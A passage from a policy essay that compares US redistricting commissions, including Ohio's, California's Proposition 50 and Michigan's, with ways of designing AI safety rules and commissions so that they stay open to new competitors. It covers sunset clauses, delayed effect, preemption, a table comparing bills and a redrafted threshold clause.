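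Commissions sometimes draw maps that favour a party. *Do Redistricting Commissions Avoid Partisan Gerrymanders?* (2019) compares seven commissions' maps with about 10,000 simulated ones. Grossmann, in *Redistricting Commissions, Gerrymandering, and Their Effects*, lists three of seven commissions, Arizona's, New Jersey's and Virginia's, as having failed to avoid partisan advantage, though the last two were not independent of politicians. Good Authority's *Redistricting commissions draw fairer districts than politicians do* concludes that commissions generally draw fairer maps than politicians do, and that the evidence on competition is more mixed. Persily was therefore too pessimistic about whether neutral redistricting is possible, but right that it is hard to establish.

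### Commissions that politicians could ignore

Ohio's commission consists of the governor, two other statewide officials and four members chosen by legislative leaders. It draws the state legislature's districts, and it can draw the congressional map if legislators can't agree on one across parties. If the commission also fails, the majority party can pass a congressional map alone, but that map lasts for only two elections. In 2022 the state's supreme court struck down five of the commission's state legislative maps and two congressional maps. At one point the commission hired two outside experts, then dropped their nearly finished map and passed a slightly altered version of one that the court had already rejected. Federal judges eventually ordered the state to use a rejected map because the election was so soon.

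Ohio voters rejected a citizens' commission in 2024, after state officials wrote in the ballot description that its members would be "required to gerrymander". Ohio also makes maps passed by only one party expire early. This was meant as a penalty, but it gave the majority another chance to draw the map. The replacement, adopted in October 2025, was intended to give Republicans two more seats. Democrats on the existing commission voted for it, probably because they feared a worse one.

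New York's redistricting commission could only propose maps, and legislative leaders appointed eight of its ten members. In 2022 the members split evenly and sent the legislature two rival plans. The Democratic majority rejected both and drew its own map, which the state's highest court struck down. In 2024 the commission agreed on a map by nine votes to one, but the legislature rejected it and passed a modified version.

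Utah's voters approved a commission in 2018 through an ordinary law instead of a constitutional amendment. Two years later the legislature rewrote the law to make the commission purely advisory, and in 2021 it ignored the commission's maps. The state's supreme court ruled in 2024 that legislators could not freely undo a government reform passed by voters, and a judge imposed a new congressional map in November 2025. By then the legislature's map had been used in two elections.

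### The redistricting contest of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In August 2025, at President Trump's request, Texas's legislature adopted a new map designed to gain Republicans five seats. California's Democrats wanted to respond in kind, but an independent commission drew the state's districts. The legislature could amend the commission's governing statute only if the commission recommended the change by a cross-party vote, but legislators could ask voters to amend the state constitution.

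The result was Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's congressional map with one from the legislature. The legislature did not have to follow the commission's criteria, and its map applies until the commission draws another after the 2030 census (California Legislative Analyst, *Analysis by the Legislative Analyst*). Voters approved the measure on 4 November 2025 by 7,453,339 votes to 4,116,998, or 64.4% (California Secretary of State, *November 4, 2025, Statewide Special Election*, 2025).

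Californians were unwilling to follow fair rules when other states did not, but they had not turned against commissions in principle. The California Attorney General's *Official Title and Summary* described the measure to them as keeping the commission, responding to Texas and supporting independent commissions nationwide.

Suppose each party controls one large state where a gerrymander would gain it five seats. Each does better by redrawing its map, whatever the other does. But if both redraw, neither gains an advantage, and voters in both states have less influence over who wins. Something similar had already happened in the 2020 redistricting round. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, found that the two parties' gerrymanders together gave Republicans only about two extra seats but made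 elections less competitive.

The contest spread to other states with limits on mapmakers:

- In April 2026 Virginia's voters narrowly approved a Democratic plan to redraw their districts, but the state's supreme court invalidated it.
- Maryland's voters lifted restrictions on how districts are drawn in November, which allows more gerrymandering, as Hallas (2026), in *Maryland voters approve redistricting Question 3*, reports.
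- A Colorado measure to protect the state's commission from redrawing before 2031 won 47% of the vote and needed 55%. According to Stella (2026), in *Colorado voters reject mid-decade redistricting restrictions*, the state Democratic Party said it would "disarm Colorado".

Voters didn't always side with the party that usually wins their state. In Missouri, which leans Republican and had no commission for congressional maps, 62% of voters rejected a new Republican map.

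Democrats won the House in November 2026 with at least 257 of 435 seats. ABC News' *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026) reported that they held seats Republicans had redrawn to win. A party that gerrymanders spreads its supporters thinly to win more districts, so a large swing can cost it many of them at once, as in the even map of the ten-district state. But Rakich (2026) calculated in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* that Republicans still won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. Those extra seats didn't change who controlled the House in 2026, but that many would have mattered in 2024, when Republicans won it by 220 seats to 215.

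### When a commission survives

Constitutional status, which Utah's commission lacked, helps a commission mostly by slowing politicians down. In January 2024 two Michigan Republicans introduced *House Joint Resolution L* to abolish the state's commission, but abolishing it takes a constitutional amendment, and the proposal never reached the ballot. Washington's governor said in 2026 that he would support a new map if Democrats won two-thirds of both chambers, and they fell three seats short in the state senate. New York's legislature must pass its proposed amendment again after the 2026 elections and then hold a referendum, so it couldn't redraw the map in time for those elections.

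A constitutional commission still depends on the public, because a majority of voters can usually suspend it. Opponents of Michigan's commission sued to keep the proposal off the ballot, arguing that it changed too much of the constitution for an initiative. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against them in *Citizens Protecting Michigan's Constitution v. Secretary of State* (2018), and 61% of voters approved the proposal. But support for a fair process may be shallow. Grossmann summarizes the research as showing that commissions don't raise people's confidence in redistricting, which depends on whether they like the party in power.

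Proposition 50 suggests that it matters even more whether rivals follow the same rules. British and Canadian commissions draw every seat in the national parliament, so no party has to fear that its opponents are gerrymandering elsewhere. Congress could require commissions in every American state. The House passed a bill to do so in 2021, but the Senate did not.

### Could a similar body set AI standards?

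Under the July FRONTIER Act, one official, the Under Secretary, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and decide whether to raise the thresholds. A commission could make these decisions instead, and parts of California's and Michigan's designs would suit it. Leading developers, smaller ones and safety groups could each strike a few names from a list of qualified people, and a lottery could choose members from the rest, so no company could place an ally. For a federal commission, the lottery might have to choose nominees rather than members, because the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials with significant power.

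A rule requiring votes from several groups would be harder to copy, because voters register with parties but AI companies don't divide into lasting camps. Amazon's Ergo is the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure, but Amazon is also one of the three companies that dominate the cloud. A startup that builds its products on Claude might vote with Anthropic. Vetoes also affect AI rules differently. A state has to redraw districts of unequal population after a census, but an AI threshold can stay where it is indefinitely, so a veto helps whoever likes the current one. If members couldn't agree, California's use of outside experts would be much better than Michigan's lottery, since nobody should choose a test for biological weapons at random.

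The commission would also need criteria ranked by priority, with safety above ease of entry. Michigan's requirement to measure unfairness is more useful here than California's ban on considering who would benefit, because members who ignored companies' positions could still choose a threshold that happened to cover only the leaders' closest challenger. Members should calculate which companies the threshold would cover and what it would cost them, then publish the calculation.

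California's commission draws its maps and then has little to do for most of a decade. AI rules may need changing every few months, so the members of an AI commission would serve continuously, and companies would have time to build relationships with them. The commission would also face the pressure that led to Proposition 50, to set aside rules that rivals don't follow. If China had no comparable rules, an American president could call the commission's standards unilateral disarmament, and companies that disliked the standards would have an incentive to agree. Congress could override the commission with an ordinary law.

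The greatest difference between redistricting and AI safety is who has the knowledge. Anyone can download census figures and past election results, draw a rival map and show that the official one is unfair, whereas the company that trained a frontier model holds most of the evidence about its dangers. Even with public data, lay commissioners can come to depend on experts. In 2023 federal judges struck down 13 state legislative districts in and around Detroit because Michigan's commission had sorted voters by race. The commissioners had followed their consultants' advice on how many Black voters to put in each district.

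Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would increase this dependence. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so even Michigan's six-year bar would exclude everyone who has worked there. California's ten-year bar would exclude most people who have trained a large language model. Loosening the bar would let in people with conflicts of interest, as it would with auditors.

Dividing the work would ease this problem. Technical staff could run the tests and explain the results, and members without industry ties would then make the decisions. Some of the staff could come from industry, provided they no longer had a financial stake in it. The staff would need a legal right to examine unreleased models and internal safety records. They would also need a guaranteed budget, like Michigan's, large enough to pay for computing and attract skilled people. The members would need money to hire other experts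 when they doubted the staff's findings.

British Columbia's assembly shows that randomly chosen people can master a difficult subject within a year if their teachers have little to gain from what they decide. Such people could reasonably decide how much extra risk the public should accept to keep the AI market open. They could not tell whether a developer's test measured that risk correctly, and the commission's other members would need independent testers to do so.

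## Which drafting choices would keep safety rules open to new competitors?

Congress is unlikely to hand AI rules to a commission soon, but it can write protections for newcomers into an ordinary statute. Most of the available protections have precedents in other fields. Nearly all of them reduce safety somewhat, and a determined leading company can get around each one.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

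A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless the legislature enacts it again. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from the rule's opponents to its defenders. In 1978, Congress similarly set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board.

A sunset clause can let a useful rule lapse because of an unrelated dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies warn each other about threats without antitrust liability, needs periodic renewal. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency helped to hold up a long-term extension. Renewal votes also favour companies with lobbyists. A leading developer could offer its support in exchange for an amendment, which companies not yet founded could not do. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules that keep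 companies out, such as licence requirements, better than they suit incident reporting.

A scheduled review keeps the rule in force but makes officials reconsider it. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main pollution limits every five years. The agency still left its 1978 limit on airborne lead unchanged for three decades, until a lawsuit forced a review and the agency cut the limit by 90%. A review date is therefore much more effective if outsiders can sue when officials miss it.

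Reviews also need to consider both tightening and loosening the rules. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which American banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold, had about $210 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve put part of the blame on lighter supervision. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. It can suggest broadening or narrowing them, but only the legislature can make the change. Current leaders could still influence any such review, because they hold most of the evidence about how much computing a dangerous ability requires.

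### Delayed effect

Legislators who can't tell whom a rule will favour have less reason to write it to benefit a friend. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule discussed devices that create this uncertainty in "Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law" (2001). The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. Under the American Constitution, for example, a change in congressional pay can't take effect until after the next House election. A member who votes for a raise may lose the seat before it takes effect, although re-election is common enough that most members can guess who will receive it.

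A two-year delay before a rule takes effect could make it hard to predict which AI leader the rule would help, since four companies have had a plausible claim to the best model in recent years. But all four will probably still be large. Delay is therefore a reasonable safeguard for rules that distinguish between big companies, such as the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending test, but it does little for startups. The July bill requires 180 days before a new threshold takes effect, which gives companies time to prepare but is too short to make the beneficiaries hard to predict.

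Waiting also creates safety risks. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer would need only about a fifth as much by the time those provisions took effect. The draft reduces this risk by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately. Other laws could also grant emergency powers early and delay only the provisions that sort companies into groups.

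Sunset clauses and delayed start dates work against each other, since a delay makes it harder to predict who will gain from a rule and a sunset makes it easier. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that people agree more easily on fair rules when the rules will last, because nobody can foresee whom they will favour decades later. But a lobbyist can predict quite well who will gain from a rule that starts next month and lapses in three years.

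### Duties scaled to danger and size

American regulation of medical devices bases what a company has to prove on the device's risk, and it reduces fees for small companies. A tongue depressor needs very little paperwork, for example, while a new type of pacemaker needs FDA approval. The smallest companies pay nothing for their first major application.

AI laws mostly use size to decide which duties apply. The July FRONTIER Act includes some sensible scaling. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that companies in the Act's middle tier could hire a competent auditor who has no federal licence, which would help them if licensed auditors were scarce.

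Scaling duties by danger would cover small companies with dangerous models that size tests miss, but the leaders could lobby over which dangers count. A leader with excellent biological safeguards and mediocre cybersecurity would want the strictest duties to apply to biological risks. Legislators could name the dangers in the statute and let officials add others only after publishing evidence.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

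American merger law protects applicants with a deadline. Under a 1976 statute, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information, and officials who want to stop the merger have to persuade a court. This approval by default is tolerable because the government can break up a merged company later. It would also suit most closed AI models, but not highly capable open-weight ones, which nobody can recall after release.

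A company refused a licence should get the same good protections that the July FRONTIER Act would give a company under an emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. Each order would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

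Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order also applies to modified versions of the model it names, unless the order exempts them. A startup that adapted another company's model could therefore lose its only product because of a dispute between that company and the government. The startup should have its own right to a hearing.

Officials can get around a deadline for deciding an application by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, so a law should let them do this only once unless the model changes. Leading companies can also cause delay by appealing against a rival's approval, much as airlines prolonged cases before the Civil Aeronautics Board. They should be able to submit evidence that a rival's model is dangerous, but not to delay its release by arguing that the market is already well served.

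### Public tests and computing

If the government develops a test and publishes it, a newcomer doesn't have to pay to develop its own. Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software for free in 2024. In the United States, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the government's AI standards centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That would have paid for twenty $5 million evaluations a year if the centre had spent the money on nothing else.

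The July bill provided no money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the official who would write the rules. An underfunded regulator would probably borrow its tests from the current leaders.

OpenAI's proposed federal framework lists duties that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, would have to be carried out in sequence because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. A statute could follow that order by starting each evaluation duty only after the government publishes a test that any developer can run. The public would be less protected until then, so legislators should set a date after which a temporary test applies if the government has not published one.

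Subsidised computing would help newcomers with their largest expense. SB 53 calls for a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but building it depends on later funding. If a government bought the computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, much of the subsidy would go to companies that already dominate the market. A newcomer could also use subsidised computing to build something dangerous, so recipients should have to accept the relevant tests.

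### Limits on industry staff

After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created a board in 2002 to set company auditing standards, which the accounting profession had previously written for itself. The statute requires exactly two of the board's five members to be current or former certified accountants. They provide some expertise, but the other three members can outvote them.

KPMG hired staff from the US audit oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the resulting charges. A leading AI company could similarly hire an official who knows the secret questions in a government test. Legislators should therefore restrict the jobs officials can take after they leave, as well as the jobs they held before, and should provide pay for officials during any waiting period.

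The EU's AI Act requires its panel of scientific advisers to be independent of AI companies. But Europe's private standards bodies, whose members include company employees, write many of the detailed standards that support the Act. Keeping company employees off the panel achieves little if the same companies write the standards that officials approve. Excluding them at every level, however, would reduce safety, because it would remove most people who know how frontier models behave.

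### A required competition review

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes a Competition Assessment Toolkit for officials who draft rules. It begins with four questions:

- Does the rule limit the number or range of suppliers?
- Does it limit their ability to compete?
- Does it reduce their incentive to compete?
- Does it limit customers' choices or information?

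If any answer is yes, officials are supposed to study the effect and compare less restrictive alternatives. In a 2013 review of Greek law, the OECD found 555 restrictions in four sectors, including tourism and food processing, and estimated that reform would be worth about €5.2 billion a year.

A release licence would fall under the toolkit's first question. Less obviously, the White House's accord with six AI companies would also raise a concern, because the checklist treats industry self-regulation as a warning sign. But the toolkit needs adjusting for AI safety, because it flags quality standards higher than well-informed customers would choose, and an AI catastrophe could harm people who never bought anything from the developer.

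Leading companies could use a competition review to delay any safety rule they disliked. To limit delays, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might get 60 days to publish an opinion, after which the regulator could proceed with or without it. The review should also consider companies that do not exist yet. A 1980 American law makes agencies analyse how rules affect small businesses, but agencies can skip the full analysis by certifying that the effect is not significant, and future companies have no current costs to count.

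### Should federal law displace state law?

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, affects who can write rules as well as what the rules require. For three years, the June draft would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models. The July FRONTIER Act was narrower but had no end date. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed it at the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

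The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June clause but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, the group and many others asked for a federal floor that states could exceed. The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE would all leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Celeste Maloy, SAFE's Republican sponsor, said it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. But the September draft from Senate negotiators would override state AI laws, as Stan reported, and Anthropic's draft bill would displace some of them, according to Bot Mutiny.

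The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that supporters of a single rule argue that consistent standards help innovation. A company that has just outgrown the exemptions would benefit most, because it might otherwise pay for several evaluations. A startup that trains its models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations would save little beyond some legal fees, because the three state laws require almost nothing of it. Those laws also cover much the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

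Issacharoff argues that lockups tend to last until someone outside disrupts them, and the argument for keeping state laws is similar. A leading company has to win only once if Congress is the only rule-maker, but when states also make rules, a group that loses in one can try another. California's SB 1047 would have created a state board for frontier models and required audits, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). After the governor vetoed it, the legislature passed the milder SB 53, and Illinois later required the outside evaluations that California had dropped. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance around the world.

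States can also lock out newcomers, as Georgia did with its signature requirements. AI companies can hardly keep a model out of one state, so a single state's bad rule could affect the whole country. A federal floor doesn't prevent this, because it only stops states from being too lenient. If a state required a $5 million audit from every developer above 10²⁴ operations, its law would be "stronger" than SB 53 but much worse for newcomers. Congress could let states add safety duties but forbid them to demand more from a newcomer than from a leader whose model is equally dangerous.

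Car emissions law offers a compromise between a single federal standard and different rules in every state. California can set stricter limits than the federal government if it obtains a waiver, and other states can copy California's limits but can't write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards, and the federal government isn't the only rule-maker. Congress could similarly let states choose between the federal AI rules and one stricter alternative, which would spare small companies from having to follow many different rules. Congress could also take that choice away later, just as it voted in 2025 to cancel three of California's waivers.

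If Congress displaces state laws, it should first make sure that federal rules replace them. The July bill's preemption did not depend on the federal duties, so it could have survived if a court had struck those duties down. A better clause would delay preemption until the federal rules took effect and restore state law if those rules lapsed.

### How the laws and bills compare

The table applies the five questions of the lockup test. "Good" means a reassuring answer. The marks for the revised FRONTIER Act are based on the assumption that it keeps the July tiers.

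| | Who shaped it? | Heavier burden on challengers? | Does the burden track danger? | Would a more open rule protect as well? | Can outsiders get it revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mixed: Anthropic helped shape the exemption, and the duties resemble leaders' existing practice | Good: the fullest duties start at $500 million in revenue | Poor: dangerous models below 10²⁶ operations escape | Good: disclosure excludes almost nobody, though small modifications need a clear exemption | Mixed: officials review definitions yearly, but only legislators can change them |
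| EU AI Act | Mixed: leaders and challengers both lobbied, and industry helped draft the code | Mixed: the threshold is low and ignores revenue, but developers can contest coverage | Good: officials can add dangerous models below the threshold | Mixed: help with costs would spare small developers without reducing safety | Good: thresholds can move both ways, and independent scientists can raise alerts |
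| FRONTIER, July | Good: sponsors published a draft and changed it after outside criticism | Good: the heaviest duties reach about five companies | Poor: revenue tests exempt some laboratories with large budgets | Mixed: equal deadlines and gradual duties would be as safe | Poor: thresholds can only rise, and states lose a role |
| FRONTIER, revised | Mixed: it builds on the same consultation, but has lost formal bipartisan support | Mixed: companies may need both federal and state evaluations | Mixed: state laws cover some companies that the federal tiers miss | Mixed: accepting equivalent state tests would save money | Mixed: people who lose in Congress can try a state |
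| MONITOR | Unsettled: the record of outside influence is thin | Poor: waiting for approval hurts companies without other products | Unsettled: this depends on the tests and on which models need approval | Mixed: a lighter rule would do for closed models, but not for the most capable open ones | Mixed: states can go further, but appeals need firm deadlines |
| SAFE | Good: sponsors published an outline and asked for comments | Mixed: newcomers may wait for evaluators, and growth limits could preserve a lead | Good: government staff test the models themselves | Mixed: limiting growth only at the frontier would let followers catch up | Mixed: states can go further, but federal standards could favour current methods |

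Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a bad answer about danger may matter more than several good ones about competition. MONITOR has the weakest answers on competition, but it is the only one of the six that would routinely require prior approval for a dangerous open-weight model.

### Redrafting the threshold clause

The easiest improvement to the July FRONTIER Act concerns section 3(f), which lets the Under Secretary raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. A better version could read:

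> (f) COVERAGE THRESHOLDS. (1) The Under Secretary may by regulation raise or lower any threshold in paragraph (12), (15) or (22) of section 2 if published evidence shows that the change would match this Act's duties more closely to danger. (2) Each proposal shall include test results for models on both sides of the threshold, the number of developers that would gain or lose duties, the likely cost to them, and an opinion from the Federal Trade Commission on competition. (3) The Under Secretary may withhold a test result only if publishing it would help someone cause serious harm, and shall show any withheld result to the Commission and to any court reviewing the regulation. (4) Every year, the Under Secretary shall decide whether each threshold should rise, fall or stay, and publish the reasons. Any person may petition for a change, and the Under Secretary shall answer within 90 days. A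 court may enforce both deadlines. (5) A lower computing threshold may apply only to models with a specified dangerous ability. Their developers' duties shall then concern only that danger. (6) A newly covered developer has one year to comply, but incident reporting and section 8 apply after 30 days. Raising a threshold does not end the Secretary's power under section 8 over a model already covered.

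The first paragraph also corrects the July text, which cites definitions by letter although section 2 numbers them. The annual review replaces the two-yearly review, and the right to sue is included because of what happened with the lead limit. The last paragraph keeps the emergency power in section 8 available if officials raise a threshold too far.

The new power to lower thresholds creates a risk that the July version avoids. Suppose a fast follower trains its models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The leaders could press the Under Secretary to lower the threshold to 8 × 10²⁵ to cover it. The required test results would make this harder to justify if the follower's models were harmless, and the paragraph on dangerous abilities would give officials a narrower choice. But an Under Secretary who wanted to help the leaders could still pick evidence that supports the lower threshold. The July bill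 lets the Commerce Secretary appoint this official without a fixed term or Senate confirmation, so Congress should add both.

### When a small developer builds a dangerous model

If a newcomer's model is as dangerous as a leader's, no drafting choice avoids a tradeoff. Exempting the newcomer exposes the public to a risk that a leader such as Google would not be allowed to impose, but applying the rules to it may drive it out of business, which would benefit the leaders even if nobody intended that.

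The law should require the same protection from every company whose model poses the same danger, and the public should help pay for it. A company with $20 million in revenue might build a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Even if the government paid for a $5 million evaluation, the company would still have to guard the model against theft and watch for misuse, which at $10 million a year would cost half its revenue. Renting secure hosting would cost less, but the provider would probably be Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which compete with the company. Congress could require those providers to offer such hosting on equal terms, but it would then need another regulator to check the terms.

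Subsidies can't make it safe to publish a model's weights if the dangerous ability survives every attempt to remove it. The company will have to keep the model on controlled servers or build a less dangerous one. A rule that forces this choice would exclude a challenger for a good reason, provided it would also stop a leader with the same test results.
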